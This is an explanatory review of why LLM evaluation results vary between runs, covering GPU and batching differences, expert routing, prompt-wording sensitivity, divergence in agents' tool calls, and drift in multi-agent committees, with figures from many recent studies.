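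*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a provider is running the model it claims to run by feeding the provider's reply through a trusted copy that uses the same seed. More than 98% of tokens matched. But for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary differences between an A100 and the newer H200 made it hard to detect a provider raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Batch-invariant kernels don't remove such differences, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), because their results still depend on the type of GPU.

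The number of GPUs can change a model's output when a server splits each layer among them, a method called tensor parallelism. In some layers, each GPU computes part of every sum, and the server then adds the parts. One GPU may add eight products in order, from the first to the eighth. With two GPUs, each adds four products and the server combines the subtotals, which changes the rounding. Zhang and colleagues ran the AIME 2024 problems on one, two, four and eight GPUs, and the outputs differed in every configuration. For Qwen3-8B, changing only the number of GPUs changed accuracy by more than 4%. Giving each GPU a different set of whole layers doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't divide any sums.

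A server normally keeps the same GPUs from one request to the next, so differences in hardware are more likely to explain why two laboratories get different scores, or why results vary when a provider spreads its users over several kinds of machine. A tester usually can't tell from outside which machine handled a request.

### Expert routing

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for every token and selects only those with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for the last available place, a rounding difference can change which one is selected. The layer's output may then change by much more than a rounding error.

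Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routing changes. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, then fed the same text through a second program, used for training models. About 10% of the router's decisions differed between the two programs, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. When they forced the second program to use the experts that the first had chosen, the overall difference in token probabilities fell by about half, almost to the level of a model without experts, so routing had caused much of the difference. However, the two programs differ in more ways than two batches on one server do, so the 10% is not an estimate of the effect of a change in load.

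*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) also warns that a floating-point program may choose different experts when their scores are nearly tied, and avoids the problem by calculating with whole numbers.

Other users' requests could also affect routing even if there were no rounding. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can accept at once, so a token's choice of expert may depend on which other tokens are in the batch. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier research for this but don't measure it. It seems not to have mattered in the Feynman experiment, which used Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model. All 1,000 replies were identical once the experiment used batch-invariant kernels, which fix the reduction order but don't control which requests share a batch.

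## How much the wording and format of a prompt change the result

Rewording a prompt can change a test's result even when inference is deterministic, because the reworded prompt is a different input. For example, an agent on a deterministic server may always grant a refund when the prompt is "refund order please" and always refuse it when the prompt is "please refund my order".

Testers expect some changes to a prompt to make no difference. An extra space, a semicolon in place of a comma, a synonym or a new order for the worked examples usually leaves the facts, options and constraints unchanged, and a person would treat both versions alike. A programmer can make conventional software ignore extra spaces by writing code that strips them out. A language model contains no such rule and has to learn from its training data which differences don't matter. Because developers train models on instructions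 in many wordings, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls the reports of high prompt sensitivity counterintuitive.

### Formatting effects in older models

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts. A layout consisted of labels such as "Passage", the separators after them, the spacing between fields, capitalization and the numbering of options. Replacing "Passage:" with "PASSAGE:", or "(A)" with "[A]", changes the layout but not the content.

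"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested ten sampled prompt layouts on each of 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, keeping the worked examples and their order fixed. The models were LLaMA-2 in three sizes, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5. The accuracy gap between the best and worst layouts had a median of 7.5 percentage points and reached 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B. The gap remained with larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions.

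Layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, the other led by at least 2 points in a different layout about 14% of the time. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), an even smaller edit, changing only the separator between worked examples, could shift accuracy by 30 points.

### Spread, variance and flipped verdicts

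Sclar and colleagues define the spread as the best score minus the worst. If four wordings score 70, 80, 80 and 90%, the spread is 20 points. Trying more wordings can widen the spread but never narrow it, so two spreads are comparable only if the testers tried similar numbers of wordings. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, uses all the scores. Here the mean is 80%, so the variance is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 7 points.

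Both measures compare total scores, so neither registers changes that cancel out. Suppose a team runs 100 tests with wording A and again with wording B:

| | Passes with B | Fails with B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with A | 70 | 10 |
| Fails with A | 10 | 10 |

The agent passes 80 tests with either wording, so the spread and the variance are both zero. Yet 20 tests have a different verdict. If *g* of *n* tests change from fail to pass and *l* change from pass to fail, then

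change in score = (*g* − *l*) / *n*

share of flipped verdicts = (*g* + *l*) / *n*

A developer who tidied prompt A into prompt B would see ten new failures and might spend a day looking for the defect that caused them.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found this pattern in real models. They reworded questions from four benchmarks and gave them to 13 models with random sampling switched off. GPT-4o scored 79.2% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 both with the original wording and by majority vote over all the wordings, but the two methods gave different verdicts on 9.7% of the problems.

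The highest share was 23%, for the small model Qwen3-0.6B on the same benchmark. The figures for factual questions are harder to interpret, because for those questions Faghih and colleagues also counted a change from a wrong answer to no answer. On the SimpleQA benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B changed category on 21.8% of the questions but answered only about 1% correctly, so nearly all of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

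### When the grader causes the variation

A strict grader can mark the same answer right in one format and wrong in another. Suppose the correct option is B, and a reworded prompt leads the model to reply "the second one". A program that searches for the letter B records a failure. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options instead of examining a reply, a method called log-likelihood scoring. If the model would have begun its reply with "The answer is", this method scores it on a token it would not have produced at that point.

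Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged the replies, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's, so the problem is crude matching rather than automatic grading in general.

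Sclar and colleagues also scored most of their results by ranking the options' probabilities, so the scoring method may account for part of the spread in their results. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that log-likelihood scores still depend on how the answer options are phrased, even in models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their human check supports this for average scores but not for individual verdicts. People graded the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict changed at least once for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Better grading therefore doesn't remove the changes, though a single rewording would cause fewer of them than 12 templates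 together.

The wording of a judge model's prompt also affects its results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five judge models with five wordings of the same grading instructions and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Repeated runs with one wording scored 0.89. Across wordings, agreement was 0.69 when the judge checked whether evidence supported an answer, 0.47 when it compared an answer with the correct one, and 0.28 when it rated open-ended replies. Human graders who received the same reworded instructions scored 0.80.

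Rewording can also change how models grade agents' actions. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that rewording the instruction made some general-purpose models switch between "success" and "failure" on more than half of the trajectories, although the behaviour they were grading had not changed. Models trained specifically as graders changed their verdicts much less. A team that uses a judge model should therefore keep its prompt fixed and check a sample of its verdicts by hand, as Hua and colleagues did.

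### Recent models

Average scores now usually change little when a prompt's wording or format changes. In Faghih and colleagues' experiments, they typically changed by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3. *PersistBench* (2026) compared original and reworded versions of 50 test cases on one kind of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate went from 36% to 34%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable average shift in four models across 262 reworded prompts. These averages could hide individual results that flipped in opposite directions, though. Rewording seems to affect small models more. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points.

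Larger models also give steadier individual verdicts. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues found that the original verdict differed from the majority verdict on 17.7% of problems for Qwen3-0.6B and 4.1% for Qwen3-32B. The figure for GPT-4.1 was 3.1%, but its verdicts still conflicted across wordings on 15% of the problems. The Qwen3 models were more accurate and consistent when they wrote out their reasoning first, though some verdicts still flipped.

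Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that models become more consistent as they master a task. They tested nine open models under 24 conditions, which included rewordings, different worked examples and changes of temperature. On IMDB film reviews, the models classified 95 to 97% correctly and gave the same answer under all 24 conditions for 81 to 94% of the reviews. If the errors had been independent, only 33 to 54% of the reviews would have received the same answer every time, so the errors must have been concentrated in a few difficult reviews. Across all the tests, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

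A good average does not guarantee that a particular model will be consistent. On the reading test BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored one point apart, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *The Wording Effect*. They tested eight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, using an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording, but the share it solved in every wording was only 38.2%. Across all models and benchmarks, the share of problems solved in at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share solved in every wording.

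Thakur and colleagues measure that gap by finding the best and worst wording of each problem separately, whereas Sclar and colleagues' 76-point spread compares layouts that each apply to the whole test. The two figures therefore measure different things. If each of 20 wordings had an independent 5% chance of failure on any problem, the average score with any one wording would be 95%, but the model would solve only 36% of problems under all 20 wordings (0.95^20).

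Single changes also had large effects, so the way of counting doesn't explain everything. Extra whitespace alone turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, and splitting a problem into smaller questions did so for 48.9%. But language models checked the rewordings and graded the answers, and nobody compared their decisions with human judgement. In Thakur and colleagues' abridged example, the split version of a problem about the thickness of four books contains questions but no measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which was correct if the full version also left out the measurements.

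Thakur and colleagues also collected only one answer per wording, at temperature 0. Batching can change a reply even at temperature 0, so some of the 11.7% may be unrelated to whitespace. Rerunning the original wording several times, as Subasic and colleagues did with their judges, shows how many verdicts change without any edit to the prompt, and only changes beyond that number are evidence of sensitivity to wording.

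### Agents

Rabanser and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of a trend. They used the same procedure on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each as an agent on customer-service and general research tasks, with five rewordings of every task. Sensitivity to rewording varied substantially between models, and the newest were generally modestly less sensitive. Most models handled renamed tool parameters, reordered data fields and different date formats almost perfectly.

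However, their measure may give scores that are too high. It divides the success rate on reworded tasks by the original success rate and caps the result at 1. The 100 tests in the table above would get a perfect score even though 20 verdicts flipped.

Changing a prompt's wording can have very little effect when the task is well defined. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes an experiment that rotated the wording of requests to an agent over 64 episodes. The agent's success rate was 30% instead of 33% in one setup, a difference of about two episodes, and 98% instead of 97% in another.

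Wording may matter more in open-ended tasks. *Read and Ignore* (2026) examines agents that choose their own activities in public-service scenarios. In the education scenario, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, in none with one rewording, and in all with another. Because the model is also small and fairly old, the result can't show how much of the effect comes from the type of task.

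### Prompts that change without an edit

In a multi-agent system, developers write only part of each prompt. Earlier messages and tool results make up the rest, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus describe in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). If a billing agent reports "the shop charged the customer twice" in one run and "the account shows a duplicate charge" in the next, the refund agent gets a different prompt even though the tester typed the same request both times. Deterministic inference for the refund agent alone can't prevent this, because the change comes from random sampling in the billing agent. In a committee, the reworded message may reach several agents at once.

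Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that small differences in wording can accumulate into very different outputs, but they offer no measurements. The effect was negligible in the forecasting system presented in *KairosAgent* (2026), where one component describes the shape of a data series and another uses the description to make a forecast. Rewording the descriptions changed the mean squared error by at most 0.002, from starting values of 0.583 and 0.429. This is reassuring for numerical forecasts, where a slightly different output is only slightly wrong, but less so for an agent that has to choose between "approve" and "deny", where any change in the output reverses the decision.

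Software also inserts text that is easy to overlook, such as the current time, a session number, the customer's name or search results. A prompt that begins with "Tuesday, 09:14" has different tokens a minute later. Tool descriptions also enter the context, and an outside company that maintains a tool can reword its description without any change to the agent's code. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) therefore rewords tool and parameter descriptions as well as users' requests.

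Some differences between prompts can legitimately change the result. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, a new date can change the answer to a question about a return, but a new session number should not. The tester has to decide which differences should matter, and needs a record of the complete prompt that each model received. Someone who compares only the typed requests will see identical inputs and may blame random sampling for a failure that a changed tool description caused.

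## How one changed token alters an agent's whole run

Changing one token in a chatbot's reply alters the wording and perhaps the answer. In an agent's output, it may also cause the surrounding program to take a different action, and the model then has to continue from the result.

Suppose a customer asks a refund agent for the money back on order A173. In one run, the agent calls "lookup_order", the database returns last week's delivery date, and the agent issues the refund. In another run, a near tie between two tokens resolves differently, and the agent calls "escalate_case". The tool returns a message that a human colleague will reply within two days, and this message enters the agent's next prompt in place of the delivery date. Because the prompts now differ, even deterministic inference would not make the two runs match again. If the agent has already paid a refund or sent an email,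 it can't undo that action by noticing the mistake later.

Many changed tokens do not alter the course of the run. An agent that writes "I will check" instead of "Let me check" may still make the same tool call with the same arguments. But the new wording stays in the context, so it can shift the logits at a later step.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the same task, which was to add a method to Paginator, the part of the website-building toolkit Django that splits long lists into pages. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the "search" run, the agent assumed a file path and looked only inside that file, which was the right one, but it inserted the method in the wrong place, broke the syntax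 and failed the task. In the "check" run, the agent searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and succeeded.

The example shows how a small change can lead to a failure, but not how much of the failure was due to token 94. Many later choices in both runs could also have affected the outcome. To measure the token's effect, testers would have to continue many runs from each wording and compare their success rates.

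### Length and the chance of a change

Let *q* be the probability that a token differs between two runs when all the text before it is the same. Each token then stays the same with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* is equal for all tokens and the changes are independent of one another, all *L* tokens of a run stay the same with probability (1 − *q*)^*L*, so

P(at least one change) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*L*

For *q* = 0.001 and *L* = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A run of 100 tokens has a 10% chance of a change, and one of 5,000 tokens has a 99% chance. *L* includes only the tokens that the model generates, not the text that tools return.

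Real runs don't meet these assumptions exactly. *q* varies between tokens because logit margins differ. If the changes are independent, the chance of at least one change equals or exceeds what the formula gives for the average *q*. If the changes tend to occur in the same runs, the chance is lower. Suppose half of all runs take place on a lightly loaded server where nothing changes, and *q* is 0.002 in the other half. The average is still 0.001, but the chance of a change in 1,000 tokens falls to about 43%.

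The formula also counts harmless changes. If only one change in ten alters a tool call, the chance that a run contains such a change is about 10% at 1,000 tokens and 63% at 10,000. These estimates are rough because they assume that a harmless change leaves later probabilities unchanged.

### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. An agent has to repair the code, and automatic tests decide whether it succeeded. The study used Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding agents), and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the programs that supply an agent's tools and run its loop. One was nano-agent, a minimal scaffold the researchers wrote, and the other was R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to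 train it. Each model and scaffold pair attempted all 500 problems ten times at the recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 runs with an average of about 31 tool calls each.

The table gives the mean percentage of problems solved and the standard deviation across ten repeats.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
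| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within each set of ten repeats, the best score was 2.2 to 6.0 points above the worst. A developer who ran the benchmark once before and once after an edit could therefore see a 3-point gain even if the edit did nothing. The standard deviation was not lower at temperature 0 in any of the six rows. It was higher in four, although ten repeats are too few to show that the increase is real.

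Greedy decoding delayed the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56, and for Qwen3-32B from token 9 to token 32. Under the length formula, a median of 56 corresponds to a *q* of about 1.2%, because 0.988^56 is about one half. This is within the 0.3% to 1.3% range that Chu and colleagues measured when they changed the batch. A delay of about 50 tokens is tiny for an agent that makes dozens of tool calls, so it isn't surprising that the scores still varied.

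DeepSWE-preview's success rate on nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 showed no significant difference. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. Testing that model at temperature 0 would have understated its success rate by about a third without making the score more repeatable.

As with reworded prompts, many results on individual problems change even when the overall score stays steady. At its recommended temperature on R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so results on 37.4% of the problems varied between attempts. Even at temperature 0, where a retry ideally changes nothing, allowing Devstral-2 five attempts on R2E-Gym instead of one raised the share of problems solved by 24.9 percentage points.

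SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing as a measure of ability. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated it "Flawed" in September 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

These faults matter less for the spread between repeats, since every repeat uses the same problems and tests, but they can still affect its size. A memorised problem that the agent always solves, or an impossible one that it always fails, adds nothing to the spread. A test that accepts only one of two correct repairs adds to it, because it turns a harmless difference between runs into a different verdict. The figures are good evidence that agents' results vary between identical runs, but not a reliable estimate of how much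 they would vary on a sound benchmark.

### Same tools, different arguments

Bjarnason and colleagues compared tokens and final verdicts, while Yagubyan examined the tool calls in between. Yagubyan ran six models at temperature 1.0, ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The ten simulated tools always returned the same result for the same arguments, so any difference between runs had to begin with the model.

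Yagubyan compared the tool sequences of two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. If one run calls search, read and send, and another calls only search and send, they differ by one edit, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Argument similarity is the number of matching values divided by the number of distinct values across both calls. Two calls that name the same guest but different dates share one value out of three, which gives 0.33.

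The average similarity was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Argument similarity was lowest, at 0.52, on four deliberately vague tasks such as helping to prepare for tomorrow's meetings. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word.

Yagubyan also graded every run and found that 77.1% were correct. Where a model's tool sequences were most alike, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. Similarity of arguments had no significant relation to correctness, so Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign. The grading may have favoured this result, because it required certain tools but checked only the key arguments against loose patterns. Variation in arguments can be harmful, such as when an email goes to a different recipient, though rewording a search query usually isn't.

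About 60% of the first differences occurred in the first two steps, which is less striking given that even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), four models answered 200 questions that required combining facts from several articles, ten times each at temperature 0.7. The number of different action sequences per ten runs ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. For all four models, questions that took more steps also produced more distinct sequences, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.74. The length formula predicts this, but hard questions may also make runs both longer and less consistent.

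The length of a run does not explain the differences between models. In a second experiment, on 50 coding problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 53 steps and Llama 28, but the number of steps varied by about 18% of its mean for Claude and 69% for Llama.

### Stable verdicts and changing actions

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency separately from trajectory consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, even if it takes different steps in each run.

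An experiment with financial agents shows that repeated runs can reach the same decision through different tool calls. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs on invented cases. In one task, the agent investigated faulty data and decided whether to repair it, quarantine it or escalate the case. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Some of the differences were only in order, but on 44% of the cases at least one run used a tool that another did not.

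One case concerned a trade with a negative price. All three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that alerts a human. An oracle that checks only the decision would treat the three runs as identical. The 84% may also be too high, because the program recorded "quarantine" by default whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's text.

Identical tool sequences don't guarantee identical decisions either. On a second task, involving suspicious transactions, GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order on three cases but reached different decisions about them.

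Hidden differences are more serious when the actions are medical orders. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a benchmark with a simulated patient-record system. The agents could order tests, request medication and refer patients. They ran on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, both compressed to four bits per parameter. Each model ran every task five times at temperature 0.05 and five times at 0.7, for 1,000 runs in total.

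With Llama at a temperature of 0.7, at least one run placed an order on 43 of the tasks, and the orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks, the agent placed an order in some runs and none in others. On 28, the orders differed in medical code, recorded value, medication or dose. At a temperature of 0.05, Llama's orders differed on 11 of 21 tasks and Qwen's on 3 of 20, so how often orders differed depended heavily on the model and settings.

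Llama failed 22 of its 43 tasks in all five runs, and it passed none in all five. Across both models and both temperatures, 38 tasks had the same verdict in every run even though the agent's orders changed. Of these, 36 failed every time and two passed every time. In the two that passed, the orders differed only in the label beside an identical procedure code. The study therefore shows agents failing in different ways under the same verdict, but it found no case in which an agent passed every time while ordering different treatment. Stronger models would better test whether that happens.

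Some orders differed only in the address the agent sent them to. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to two of these addresses on the benchmark's own record server, the server created the order at one address and rejected it at the other. During the benchmark, however, the program reports success for any order in a readable format, so an agent that used the wrong address had no reason to try again.

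In three referral tasks, Qwen placed the order in four runs out of five. In the remaining run, it wrote a malformed request, received an error and repeated the mistake when it retried. The error message gave the agent a chance to recover, but the faulty request was also in its context, and the agent may have copied it.

### Runs that end without a verdict

Repeated runs can also differ because some never reach a verdict. In *ARIA*, Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026) present a multi-agent system that tests car touchscreen software. One agent decides what to press, another finds the button, a third checks the choice and a fourth judges the result. They ran six test scenarios five times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

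Three scenarios had the same result in every run. In two more, the agents reached the correct verdict in four runs but stopped with an error in the fifth because they had used up their attempts to identify a button. The last scenario, switching on a Wi-Fi access point, produced one "OK" verdict, two "BUG" verdicts and two errors. Azevedo and colleagues write that completed runs never gave conflicting verdicts, which is true of the other five scenarios but contradicted by their own results for this one.

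They also report that longer scenarios were less stable. The Wi-Fi scenario was the longest, with about 80 model calls per run. But a language-selection scenario with about 67 calls gave the same verdict five times, and six scenarios are too few to establish the pattern.

The language scenario contained a known defect, and the system reported it in all five runs. This consistency may not show reliable detection, because the system also reported many defects that didn't exist. In a larger evaluation of 30 scenarios, only 5 of its 13 "BUG" verdicts were right. A system that tends to report "BUG" when it fails to carry out a test correctly would also give that verdict in all five runs.

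### Where repeated runs agree

Some agents get nearly the same total score on every run. *MemCode* (2026) ran a system for remembering long conversations six times at temperature 0, and the system's scores on 1,540 questions stayed within 0.84 points, partly because the test is large. If individual verdicts varied equally in both tests, scores on 1,540 questions would spread only about 57% as widely as scores on 500, because more of the changes cancel out.

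*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) ran a full tool-calling benchmark three times. The scores had standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6, and the ranking of the models did not change. When a judge model graded a fixed set of trajectories three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. The judge may therefore have caused much of the small spread, although three repeats are too few to separate variation in grading from variation in the agents' runs precisely.

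Agents can also repeat their actions closely. Mehta found that, at temperature 0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each repeated the same action sequence in all five runs of each of 20 questions. In Khatchadourian's study, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B made the same decision with the same tool sequence in all eight runs of each of 50 suspicious-transaction cases. Eight matching runs are stronger evidence of repeatability than three, because an agent that picks one option 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a 73% chance of making the same choice in three runs but only a 43% chance in eight.

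Repeated runs can also agree because of how the service handles sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini 3 Pro at first produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of Mehta's runs. The service did not fully apply the temperature unless the request also set top-p below 1. Once Mehta set top-p to 0.95, the model averaged 3.2 different sequences per ten runs.

A multi-agent system can have fairly stable outcomes too. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) tested a system in which some agents plan a data-processing job and others write the code for it. The system answered 100 database questions three times at temperature 0. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the verdict was the same in all three runs on 93 questions, though the system failed all three times on 28 of them. The verdict was the same on 78 questions with DeepSeek-3.2 and on 79 with GPT-4o.

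The system runs its code on samples of the data and rewrites the code after an error, so two runs that make different mistakes can both end with working code. This may prevent some differences from reaching the result. Across a larger set of tasks, the code succeeded on the first attempt 65% of the time and within three rewrites 95% of the time. Khurana compared only the verdicts, so the plans and code behind matching verdicts may still have differed.

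## How small differences spread between agents

When an agent's message changes by one token, every agent that reads it gets a different prompt. The difference may then cancel out or grow, depending on how the agents combine their work.

If agents answer separately and vote, random variation partly cancels out. Suppose an agent chooses option A in 80% of its runs and option B in the rest. A majority of five such agents chooses A about 94% of the time, which lowers the chance that two runs disagree from 32% to 11%. The benefit disappears if each agent is equally likely to choose A or B, because the majority is then equally likely to choose either.

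Agents that talk to each other can also average out their differences. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave each of two to eight GPT-3.5 agents a random starting number and asked the group to agree on one. Most agents moved to the group's average, and the final number varied less in larger groups. This may be partly because an average of eight random numbers varies less than an average of two. In one run, an agent wrongly concluded that all the others would move to 81. It moved there itself, and the others gradually followed.

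Such feedback can make runs differ even if it has no effect on average. For example, suppose an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The expected share of red balls stays at one half. But in any single trial, the share settles at a value that depends largely on the first few draws and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

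Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) model a debate between agents in *Debate or Vote*, and *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compares their model to this kind of urn. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent it heard give that answer. Choi and colleagues prove that, in this model, the expected probability of a correct answer stays the same from round to round. A debate could therefore leave average accuracy unchanged while separate runs settle on different answers.

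*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing theory, in which a correct answer in one round makes correct answers more likely in the next. In Choi and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, five independent votes averaged 76.9% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate.

### Twenty versions of the same policy question

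*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) tested whether a committee of agents is stable when its server is fully deterministic. Five agents, all based on Qwen2.5-7B with greedy decoding, discussed a policy scenario for 20 rounds. The 12 scenarios covered immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance, and each offered three options. In every round, each agent read the scenario, a table of the committee's positions and up to 15 earlier arguments, then wrote an argument and rated the options with three numbers that added up to 1.

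Exact reruns produced identical records. The researchers then changed only the text of each scenario, using 20 versions: the original, ten rewordings by a language model and nine versions with different formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same numbers, options and constraints.

To compare the runs, they averaged the five agents' preferences in each round *t*. This gave a list of three numbers, *p_i*(*t*), for each run *i*. They then calculated the average distance between all pairs of runs:

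*D*(*t*) = 2 / (*R*(*R* − 1)) × Σ_(i<j) ‖*p_i*(*t*) − *p_j*(*t*)‖

Here *R* is the number of runs, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. If the average preferences are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in one run and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) in another, the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. Twenty versions make 190 pairs.

The index λ is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of *D*(*t*) over rounds 3 to 20. A positive λ means the runs moved apart. If *D* grows by the same percentage every round, it is *e*^(17λ) times as large in round 20 as in round 3.

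Although runs on the deterministic server were repeatable, λ was positive in nearly every scenario, and the versions often led to different final decisions. Shimao and colleagues define a scenario's fragility as the share of versions that did not lead to the most common decision. A fragility of 0.60 means that 8 of the 20 versions led to the most common decision. Fragility was especially high in four scenarios, one each on health, income, speech and climate.

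The agents also judged each scenario once without discussion. Fragility was often lower in this condition, particularly in the health, income and climate scenarios. Rewording had evidently changed some of the agents' opinions before they exchanged any messages, and discussion tended to increase the effect. However, the full procedure also gave each agent 20 rounds to write and reconsider. A stricter comparison would let the agents reconsider for 20 rounds without seeing each other's arguments.

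### Roles, mixed models and memory

The researchers also ran committees through commercial APIs at temperature 0, repeating the same prompts about 20 times. Here, *D*(*t*) measures the distance between runs that should have been identical, not between different wordings. Some committees used GPT-4.1-mini for all five agents. Others used a different model for each: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3-mini. In some committees, each agent also had a role, such as chairing the discussion or defending rights. The table gives the results for one health scenario.

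| Committee | λ | Growth of *D* from round 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

Roles increased divergence when all the agents used the same model but reduced it when they used different models. Across the 12 scenarios, the committee with one model and no roles usually had the lowest λ.

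The figures for mixed committees are hard to interpret because the added models may vary more between runs than GPT-4.1-mini does, even when they work alone. Testing a uniform committee of each model would show how much of the increase comes from the mixture.

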